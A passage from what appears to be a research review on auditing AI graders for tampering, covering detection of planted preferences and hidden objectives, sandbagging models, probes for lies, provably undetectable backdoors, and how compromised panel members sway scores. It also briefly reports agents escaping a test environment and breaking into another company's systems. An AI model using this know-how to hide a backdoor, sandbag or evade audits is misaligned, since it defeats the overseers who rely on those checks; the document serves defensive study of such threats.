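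Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one claim, appeared in the top 100 tokens at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would appear there by chance at 0.1% of positions.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and the researchers matched the tokens to claims they already knew. An auditor who didn't know the claims would have a harder time. "Hindi", which relates to one claim, appeared at 7.7% of positions, but so did "for", and "in" appeared at 7.6%. "XYZ" appeared at 10.4%, and the paper doesn't link it to any claim. The tokens also depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colors, which feature in a claim about answers in Spanish, while school math problems produced "odds", from a claim about how to write probabilities.

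### Amplifying a hidden preference

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, also compare a model with its base, but they make the difference visible to an auditor in ordinary conversation. They attach a cartridge to the base model. The cartridge is a small set of trained internal states that works like an invisible prompt. They train it on 5,000 everyday requests to make the base model imitate the suspected model's token probabilities as closely as possible.

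The cartridge is too small to imitate everything, so it learns the strongest and most consistent difference first. Suppose that on ordinary requests a planted preference raises the logit of "Fanta" by 2 and the rest of the fine-tuning lowers it by 1.8, leaving a net rise of 0.2, which rarely affects the text. A full copy of the model would reproduce both changes, so the preference would stay just as hidden. A cartridge that captures all of the planted preference but only half of the rest would raise the logit by 1.1.

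The researchers planted a preference for owls or for Fanta in small Llama and Qwen chat models, then had Petri, an auditing agent, interview each model many times. The table shows how often Petri named the planted preference.

| Model and preference | Suspected model | Base with cartridge | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% | 17% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% |
| Qwen, owls | 12% | 40% | 23% |
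| Qwen, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 3% |

In another experiment, they trained a Llama model with the owl preference further on school math problems, which raised its accuracy from 68.5% to 78.5%. The preference survived, and with a new cartridge the agent found it in 28 of 30 audits. This model was apparently an easy target, since the agent had found the preference in every audit before the extra training, compared with 70% in the main experiment. Even so, with a full copy the agent found it in only about 27% of audits, so the cartridge clearly helped.

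In about 25% of sessions, the agent also reported a "pro-nuclear-energy" bias that nobody had planted, and in about 60% of those sessions it reported nothing else. If an auditor ran 30 independent sessions and rejected a model whenever any session found a bias, this error alone would make rejection almost certain (1 − 0.75³⁰ is over 99.9%). Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions agree on the same preference. This rule is better, but the 25% of sessions that agreed on nuclear energy isn't far below the 40% that correctly named owls for the Qwen model. The agent was also told in its instructions that the model had a hidden preference, which probably encouraged it to find one. The experiments don't include a clean model put through the same process, so they don't show how often using a cartridge would lead an auditor to wrongly flag one.

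A tampered grader might be harder to expose than the models in this experiment. The researchers planted preferences in each model by training it to imitate a copy of itself that had a biased system prompt, and a cartridge is well suited to recovering the effect of a prompt. They warn that the method may work less well on backdoors and poisoned data, which can spread their effects over many small changes.

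Comparing a grader with its base model can't reveal anything that was already in the base. If poisoned web text gave both versions the same backdoor, it won't show up in the difference between them. For the same reason, merging two graders keeps a backdoor they share. A reward model returns one number instead of token probabilities, so neither method applies to it without changes. A judge produces token probabilities, but many hosted services don't reveal them.

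### An auditing game with four teams

Marks and colleagues built their model for a contest in which four teams tried to work out its hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models favor. Three teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model.

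This is encouraging, but the experiment was small, with only four teams and one model. The teams with access to the weights also had access to the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The model did have a hidden objective, so the contest couldn't measure false alarms.

In another 2025 contest, Taylor and colleagues gave auditors two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three that did not. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

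### Tools for reading activations

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale with their 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Half had learned a hidden behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

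Using only ordinary chat, it found the behavior in 35.5% of investigations. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on average.

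The best tool overall, which reached 58.0%, used another language model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue without the usual chat format. It needed no activations, and the researchers class it as black-box. However, most chat services don't allow prompts outside the chat format, so an auditor may have to negotiate for that access.

One of the 14 behaviors resembles a biased grader. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped to find this. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation did help, because the model often invented users who worked at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies. In the models trained less strongly against confessing, the investigator found the favoritism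 in 15 of 16 attempts when the model had learned it from documents, and in 14 of 16 when it had learned it from conversations.

White-box tools did better on a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Chat alone exposed its skepticism in 1 of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14, but having the model continue text fragments exposed it in 15.

The scoring behind these success rates was generous. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, even if the other nine were false accusations. Every model had a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't show what the investigator would report about a clean one. It might accuse a clean model wrongly, because one tool, which changed models' activations directly and was meant to make them more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. On the other hand,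 the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues.

### Training a model to review itself

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) also used the open copy of the auditing-game model, but they asked the narrower question of whether a given response from the model exploited one of the made-up preferences. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model answers with the adapter off, then the auditor switches the adapter on and asks the model to review its answer.

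The best version caught 96.6% of the responses that exploited a preference and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. Without the adapter, the model never reported exploiting a preference. None of the adapter's training examples contained the made-up preferences, so it hadn't memorized them, and some of its reviews explained the exact preference the response had exploited.

An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with no information about the made-up preferences caught 46.1% of the same responses by reading them, so those responses were odd enough for an outsider to notice. Some of the remaining improvement may come from practice at reviewing instead of access to hidden knowledge, and Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that their training data makes some shortcuts unavoidable. They also tried two to four wordings of the review request for each version and reported the best, so an auditor should expect slightly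 worse results.

Half of the test responses exploited a preference, which is far more than an auditor would usually see. If 100 of 10,000 responses exploited one, the adapter would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 465 clean ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct.

An auditor could in principle use the method to ask a judge whether it scored an answer honestly. But the adapter was poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. A simple backdoor in a judge could likewise link a phrase to a score of 5 without the model representing that score as wrong.

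### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's activations. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that, for example, lies score high and honest replies score low. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but training one requires labelled examples.

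Dietz and colleagues compared probes with their adapter on Qwen3-14B, across nine kinds of misbehavior. The probes were right 88.2% of the time on kinds they had trained on and 81.0% on new ones, while the adapter was right 93.9% and 90.6% of the time. These figures count both missed cases and false alarms as errors.

Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four chat models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer made a large difference, but access to more layers added little. For kinds of lie missing from the probe's training, the extra layers sometimes made detection worse. The study built on the Liars' Bench dataset. Liars' Bench had found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, particularly when the transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the model lied.

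An auditor would need examples of tampered verdicts to train a probe to detect them. They could create these examples by planting several backdoors in copies of the grader, then hope that the real backdoor produces similar activations.

All the language models in these experiments were chat models, including the auditing-game model, which encodes beliefs about reward models but isn't one. The detection rates may not apply to graders, which often output a single number. Fein and colleagues removed the directions linked to length and confidence from real reward models, but they already knew which biases to look for.

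### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that somebody who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their classifier answers +1 or −1, which could stand for pass and fail. Honest training produces a classifier h. Dishonest training produces a classifier h* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and change it slightly into a new input x′ for which

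h*(x′) = −h*(x)

A developer who had the key to a safety grader could turn any failing answer into a passing one with a small edit.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

P(T flags h*) − P(T flags h) ≈ 0

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags backdoored and clean classifiers at rates so close that no practical number of attempts would reveal the difference. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the classifier's size. If such a test flags 3% of clean classifiers, it also flags about 3% of backdoored ones, so its result is worthless for finding the backdoor.

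The paper proves this for two levels of access. If the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The classifier changes its verdict only when the input carries a valid signature, and nobody can forge one without the key. An auditor therefore can't find a single input on which the honest and dishonest versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

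If the auditor can also see the weights, the proof covers only two simple training methods. One is Random Fourier Features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns. The other trains a network with a single hidden layer. In both cases the attacker leaves the data and the training algorithm unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who sees the weights, the data and those random numbers still cannot tell that anything is wrong. For Random Fourier Features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the single-hidden-layer network, it assumes that nobody can efficiently solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

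Researchers have extended the white-box result to language models only in theory. Their method relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The theorem also concerns an attacker who controls the training, such as a provider or an insider. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data would usually leave traces that known methods can detect. Audits may therefore still help against the attackers most graders face, but a clean white-box audit can't prove that a grader has no backdoor.

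### Defences that don't depend on detection

A customer can try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Further training may not work, because the 2022 paper shows that an attacker can build the signature backdoor to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows how large a change the backdoor needs, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that tolerates it. For an AI grader, the nearest equivalent to adding noise would be to paraphrase each answer before grading, which should break a trigger that depends on exact wording but not one that depends on meaning.

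The customer could also have the training verified. The trainer would prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, using random numbers supplied by the customer or by several servers whose operators don't all trust one another. This would rule out the white-box backdoors in the paper, but producing the proof takes far more work than the training. The customer would also have to specify the whole procedure in advance, and a company that buys a grader because it lacks the expertise to build one can't do that.

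Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to remove some backdoors with nothing but black-box access. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for

(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calls to the program, so at most 45% of attempts go wrong. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular pair of numbers would gain nothing, because the program would almost never receive that pair.

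The method depends on a rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. The paper proves that versions of the method work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain logical functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct score for an essay or a medical answer follows any such rule, so the method doesn't yet help with language model graders.

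### Training records, signatures and pinned versions

The history of a grader can rule out some kinds of tampering that its weights can't. The table lists five common checks.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data and fine-tuning | What the developer says went into the grader | False or missing entries, or poison in the listed data |
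| Screening the training data | The data contains nothing that the screen recognizes | Poison that looks like ordinary data |
| Signed weights | Nobody has changed the file since the key's owner signed it | Tampering before the signature |
| Pinned version | The provider has promised to keep serving the same model | A broken promise, or a new system prompt |
| Identity test of a hosted model | The test requests reached the advertised model | Different treatment of other requests, or a tampered advertised model |

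Good training records name the base model, every dataset, the order of the training stages, the code and the random seeds. They are most useful for helping an auditor decide where to look. If a grader favors one company, for example, the auditor can search the preference data for that company's answers and have other people label them again. But the developer writes the records, and an insider who can poison the data may also be able to edit the records. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne describe, an insider swaps in a separately trained model. The records would then be accurate but describe the model that was replaced.

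Screening training data can miss both tampering and inherited bias. Talaei and colleagues used subliminal learning to plant preferences for owls and Fanta, training on sequences of digits that contain nothing about animals or drinks. To detect this, an auditor would have needed to know the source of the probabilities that the model learned to copy. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples can look harmless until somebody mixes them with clean ones. Screening the preference data also cannot reveal a bias that a reward model inherited from its base model.

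To sign a file of weights digitally, the developer first computes a hash, a short string calculated from the entire file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This protects users against someone who alters another developer's grader and uploads it to a public repository, but not against a dishonest annotator, because the developer would unknowingly train on the bad labels and sign the resulting weights.

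A signature on the weights also won't reveal a change to the rubric or system prompt, which can affect the verdict too. A developer could sign the rubric, system prompt and serving settings together with the weights.

Customers of a hosted grader never receive its weights file, so they can't calculate the file's hash. They usually have to rely on the provider's promise not to change the model behind a version name. Pinning a version might have spared MagicSchool the sudden drop in its pass rate after a vendor's upgrade, but it works only if the provider keeps that promise.

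### Checking which model is answering

If a hosted grader has public weights, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's answers to the same requests. Suppose the provider sends a random fraction ρ of requests to a cheaper model, as in *API-TAIL*, and the cheaper model gives a visibly different answer to a fraction d of them. If the advertised model always answers the same way, the chance of at least one mismatch in n requests is

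1 − (1 − ρd)ⁿ

With ρ = 5% and d = 20%, about 300 requests give a 95% chance of seeing one.

Small numerical differences between machines can change an honest model's answer. If 2% of honest answers don't match, the substitution raises the rate to about 3%, so a single mismatch doesn't prove substitution. The customer needs about 2,600 requests to tell 2% from 3% with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. That is affordable, but the requests should look like normal grading work, just as planted test items should.

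When a grader's weights are private, the customer has no trusted copy to compare it against. They can save the grader's answers to a set of requests and send the same requests later. Different answers would show that something had changed, but not whether the original was the model the provider advertised.

### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor can do only as much as the company allows. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of access is worth. They varied together the number of model layers the auditor sees, the number of queries it can make, and the size of the probe it can train. Then they looked for combinations that gave equally good results, which would mean an auditor could make up for less of one with more of another.

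Which resources mattered most depended on the task. For estimating how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals. Measuring a grader's average favoritism toward a company is a similar task, so an auditor who is refused the weights might reasonably ask for more free queries instead.

Another task was to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the early layers helped most, presumably because they still contain details of the input. A provider could swap responses like this to get its grader through an audit, and more queries wouldn't make up for an auditor's lack of access to the internals.

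These results are only a rough guide for auditors. In the experiments on fairness and misreported responses, the researchers trained thousands of small classifiers and had known answers for training the probes. An auditor of a single large grader doesn't have such a collection. Other auditing methods might also achieve more with the same access.

Real investigators can have much less access than these experiments assume. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

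An auditor of a grader would need the weights, the base model, the preference data and the instructions the grader receives in use. They would also need to choose their own tests without the provider's approval, and to confirm that the weights they examined are the ones producing the verdicts, for example through a hash that the serving computers report using secure hardware. Otherwise, a provider could give the auditor a clean grader and grade everyone else's answers with a different one.

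## Whether graders from different model families reduce the risk

No audit can prove that a grader has not been tampered with, so a developer may prefer a panel to a single grader. The graders on a panel all score the same answers, and a rule combines their verdicts. If they come from different companies, somebody who tampers with one grader controls only one vote.

A panel might cancel out ordinary errors, limit the damage from one tampered member, or protect against a flaw that all its members share. A panel that does one of these well may do another badly, so each benefit needs separate evidence.

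### Why developers use panels

Verga and colleagues argued for panels of graders in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Their panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single leading model on several datasets and cost up to seven times less, according to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes an evaluation tool with a built-in panel.

Safety researchers now use panels too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, counts a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety graders flag it. The graders come from Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), judges from several families voted on whether responses in different languages were harmful, and the majority verdict matched human labels about 94% of the time. We can't tell from this figure whether the panel did better than its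 best member alone.

### Effective votes

How much a panel reduces ordinary errors depends on how often its members make the same ones. Suppose there are k graders, each grader's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two graders have correlation φ. The variance of the average error is

(1 / k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The kσ² is the graders' own variances, and the rest is the covariance between every pair, counted in both directions. With n independent graders, the variance would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent graders that would do as well as the panel:

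effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine graders with φ = 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a thousand such graders would count as fewer than three independent ones.

| Graders | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.36 |
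| 32 | 7.80 | 2.44 | 1.41 |

Kohli (2026) measured the figure of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine judges from seven families. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for an event. A hundred people labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The judges also picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Each test had 1,000 items.

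Kohli then simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if each judge had kept its own error pattern but made its errors independently of the others.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
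| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and its best member outperformed the whole panel on three of the four tests. Differences in item difficulty, which the simulation estimated from how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI.

Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). A developer who sent only the disputed items to human reviewers would miss those 29 mistakes.

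Changes to the method didn't help much. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94. The more stable ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same items, whereas a developer has to choose one in advance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ran a fairer but small comparison. For each of 120 school math problems, their judges chose among 32 answers written by a very small model. The judge that had looked best on separate data chose a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, and the plain average of five judges did so for 10.0%. The difference could be due to chance, but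 picking a single judge in advance showed no advantage. The five-judge panel also beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points.

This helps reconcile the results with the case for panels. Kohli reads Verga and colleagues as comparing their panel with the average judge, which a panel can beat even when its best member does better alone. A developer who doesn't know which grader is best can therefore benefit from a panel, but most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, found that the error in quality scores fell sharply as a panel grew from one judge to three and barely changed with a fourth. They estimate that three judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

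### Does it matter which families they come from?

In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same family were only slightly more likely to err together than two judges from different families. The correlation between errors was about 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and for the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). A panel of only the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the full panel's average correlation.

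Two same-family pairs are too few to say much about families in general. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used far more data, taking multiple-choice answers from 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

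Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. Agreement was also higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points on HELM. So the members of a panel made up of the best model from each company may err together more than weaker models would.

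Some of this agreement may not come from a shared flaw. Kim and colleagues point out that one wrong answer is often closer to the truth than the others, and good models may choose it for that reason. Either way, the wrong answer gets several votes from a panel.

### Replacing strong judges with different ones

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI with 32 newer judges from ten providers. The panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine.

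The effective-vote formula treats every wrong label as the same mistake, even if one judge's label is "neutral" and another's is "contradiction". Li and colleagues also measured how much the judges' departures from the human labels varied, and compared this with the variation among independent human labels. On this measure, the 32 judges were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. But a varied panel can still be wrong on average. When they measured how closely the panel's votes matched the full spread of human opinion, the panel was worth only 2.3 to 3.75 people.

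They then tried to build better small panels by taking the five or seven most accurate judges on each test and trying every way of replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, at least one replacement raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points, and its variety, by 25% to 56%. These replacements removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panel lost little by dropping a strong judge because the strong judges had been repeating one another's votes.

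The accuracy gains are weak evidence. The researchers used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to test it, so luck could easily produce a gain of 0.1 percentage points, or one extra correct item. The gains in variety are too large to dismiss so easily. A developer with a few hundred trusted labels could use the same method but choose the panel on one half of the labels and test it on the other.

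### How close this evidence is to safety grading

Most of these measurements come from language inference and multiple-choice questions. The closest to a safety test is a further check by Li and colleagues, in which a different set of 32 judges decided whether 1,000 online comments were toxic. That panel was equivalent to only 1.68 independent votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.58. But people wrote the comments, and judging whether a comment is toxic is a different task from judging whether a model's answer would help somebody do harm.

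Safety studies more often report how much the judges agree. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same verdict on 95.2% of 250 responses when asked whether the response provided harmful help, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Neither number shows how often both judges were wrong, because two good judges agree mostly by being right. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges from several developers and found that their disagreement was inconsistent across safety criteria and kinds of harm. A panel might therefore provide the equivalent of several independent votes on one kind of harm and little more than one on another.

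### One compromised grader out of five: scores

A tampered grader doesn't make random errors, so the effective-vote formula is little help in analyzing one. Its effect depends on the rule that combines the scores. The figures in this part and the next come from arithmetic, not experiments.

If one of five graders adds 1 point to every answer from a particular company, the panel's mean score for those answers rises by 0.2 points. That will rarely matter in a test, except for answers close to the pass mark, but it can matter a lot in training. In the earlier worked example with β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.2 raises the rewarded feature's share from 5% to 74%. An attacker who knows that the panel has five members can also plant a bias of 5 points, which raises the mean by a full point.

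Unequal weights can make this worse. Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight in CAREBench, the child-safety benchmark described earlier, so a one-point bias in that judge alone would move the combined score by 0.7 points.

Using the median, or middle score, limits the effect of a large bias. Suppose five uncompromised graders would score an answer 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, giving a median of 6. If the grader that would have given a 5 is compromised and gives a 10 instead, the median rises to 7, and no higher score from that grader could raise it further. With one compromised grader out of five, the median stays between the two middle scores of the four uncompromised ones.

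For a small bias, however, the median is hardly better than the mean. The compromised grader has a one-in-five chance of giving the middle score even without the bias, and in that case the median can shift by the full amount of the bias. The table shows the average effect if the graders' honest errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Planted bias | Average rise in the mean | Average rise in the median |
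|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 points | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Any larger amount | Keeps growing | 0.30 |

An attacker who settles for a modest bias loses almost nothing when a developer switches from the mean to the median.

### One compromised grader out of five: verdicts

Safety tests often require a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose that each honest grader flags 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and that the graders err independently. Each cell of the table gives the share of violations the panel flags, then the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags.

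| Rule for flagging a response | All five honest | One never flags | One always flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three flags (majority) | 99.1% / 0.01% | 94.8% / under 0.01% | 99.6% / 0.2% |
| At least two flags | Over 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.6% / 0.2% | Over 99.9% / 7.8% |
| Any flag | Over 99.9% / 9.6% | Over 99.9% / 7.8% | 100% / 100% |

If one grader's flag is enough to fail a response, a compromised grader can't hide a violation that another grader flags. But it can fail any response, so a company could tamper with one grader to fail a rival's model. Even with no tampering, if 4% of responses were true violations, about 70% of the panel's flags would be false alarms. A majority vote avoids both problems, but misses more violations when one grader doesn't flag them.

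The catch rates in the table are too optimistic for real panels, because real graders tend to miss the same violations. If the four honest graders all miss the same 10% of violations, no rule for combining their verdicts will catch those violations.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a form of the any-flag rule in which committees accept a piece of database code only if every judge approves it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tests a milder rule, which lets a minority of the judges reject an output. Fourteen language models checked whether other models' outputs were valid. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. The minority rule caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. The models had not been tampered with, but they shared a bias toward approval, and changing the rule removed only a small part of it.

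A panel's design can weaken the two-of-three rule. One of the three graders in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Google's ShieldGemma, checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, but not for breaches of privacy. If it doesn't flag a privacy violation, both of the other graders have to, so tampering with either one would be enough to hide the violation.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, takes the median of three judges' scores. It removes any judge from the same company as the evaluated model, which is a sensible precaution against favoritism. But when only two judges remain, the benchmark averages their scores, so a compromised judge controls half of the result and no majority can overrule it.

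### Experiments with bad scores

Acharya and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a tampered panel. They took scores from 13 judges with public weights, formed panels of three, replaced up to half of the scores with bad ones, and measured how far the combined score was from reference ratings. In one dataset, HelpSteer 2, people had rated 1,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

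They compared the mean with the geometric median, which is the point z that makes this total distance as small as possible:

‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + ‖z − y₃‖

Each y is one judge's full list of scores for a response. Suppose two judges give a response about 2 for both helpfulness and correctness, and the third gives it 0 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness. Each of the third judge's scores is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other judges' scores, so the geometric median gives it less weight.

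The geometric median's benefit depended heavily on the type of bad score. When the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, its typical error was 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. When the bad scores were all zeros or the reverse of the right ones, the two methods' typical errors were within about 0.3 of each other. With no bad scores, the geometric median was up to 6.4% worse. The largest improvement, a typical error of 9.2 instead of 4,951, came from scores far outside the allowed range. A developer could reject such scores with one line of code.

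We can't learn much about backdoors from these results. The researchers corrupted scores at random across all three judges. At a rate of 30%, at least two of the three scores were bad for about 22% of responses, and no rule for combining the scores can be expected to work in those cases. A real attacker would more likely control one judge and slightly raise its scores for one company's answers, which the experiment didn't test.

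The limit on the number of dishonest evaluators shows up in practice. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), a group of evaluators, some of them dishonest, used the geometric median to choose the best of several answers. The group chose the right answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, the method's theoretical limit, but chose a dishonest agent's answer when there were more.

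Another defence is to trust some graders more than others. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) describes a network that keeps a trust weight for each grader and uses the weights to combine their scores. If graders gain weight by scoring accurately, this should help against a grader that is often wrong. But a grader with a backdoor scores accurately until the trigger appears, so it could have full weight by then.

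### Using disagreement to find the tampered grader

A panel also lets the developer compare each grader with the others. For each answer, the developer can subtract the median of the other four graders' scores from the suspected grader's score, then average the differences for each company. If the difference typically varies by 1 point from answer to answer, the average over 400 answers is accurate to about 0.1 points, so a one-point bias toward a single company would stand out.

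The developer would still have to decide whether a disagreement between graders came from tampering or from the ordinary preference that many judges show for their own family. Tampering that takes effect only on a rare trigger would also be hard to spot by comparing graders. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a few more disagreements caused by tampering would not stand out.

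### A flaw that every grader shares

If every member of a panel has the same bias, they agree with one another, and nothing looks wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the panel's own scores can reveal an error of this kind. In simplified form, grader j's score for an answer is

score_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the error that all the graders share and u_j is grader j's own error. Now suppose the true quality is lower by some amount h and the shared error is higher by h. Every score stays the same. If five graders give an answer 8, 8, 9, 8 and 9, it may deserve about 8.4, or it may deserve 5.4 and all five may have overrated it by 3 points. The scores fit both possibilities equally well.

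Disagreement between the graders depends only on their own errors. With J graders and independent error terms,

variance of the panel's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

A developer who prefers the panel whose graders agree more can choose the worse one. For example, suppose the graders on a panel of five have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.25. Their disagreement is 0.2, and the variance of the panel's error is 1.05. A second panel of five, with no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 2, has eight times the disagreement, at 1.6, but the variance of its error is only 0.4.

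Training and selection make a shared error more harmful because they favor the answers that the panel overrates most. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, the panel's expected overestimate of that answer is at most

b + √(2v ln K)

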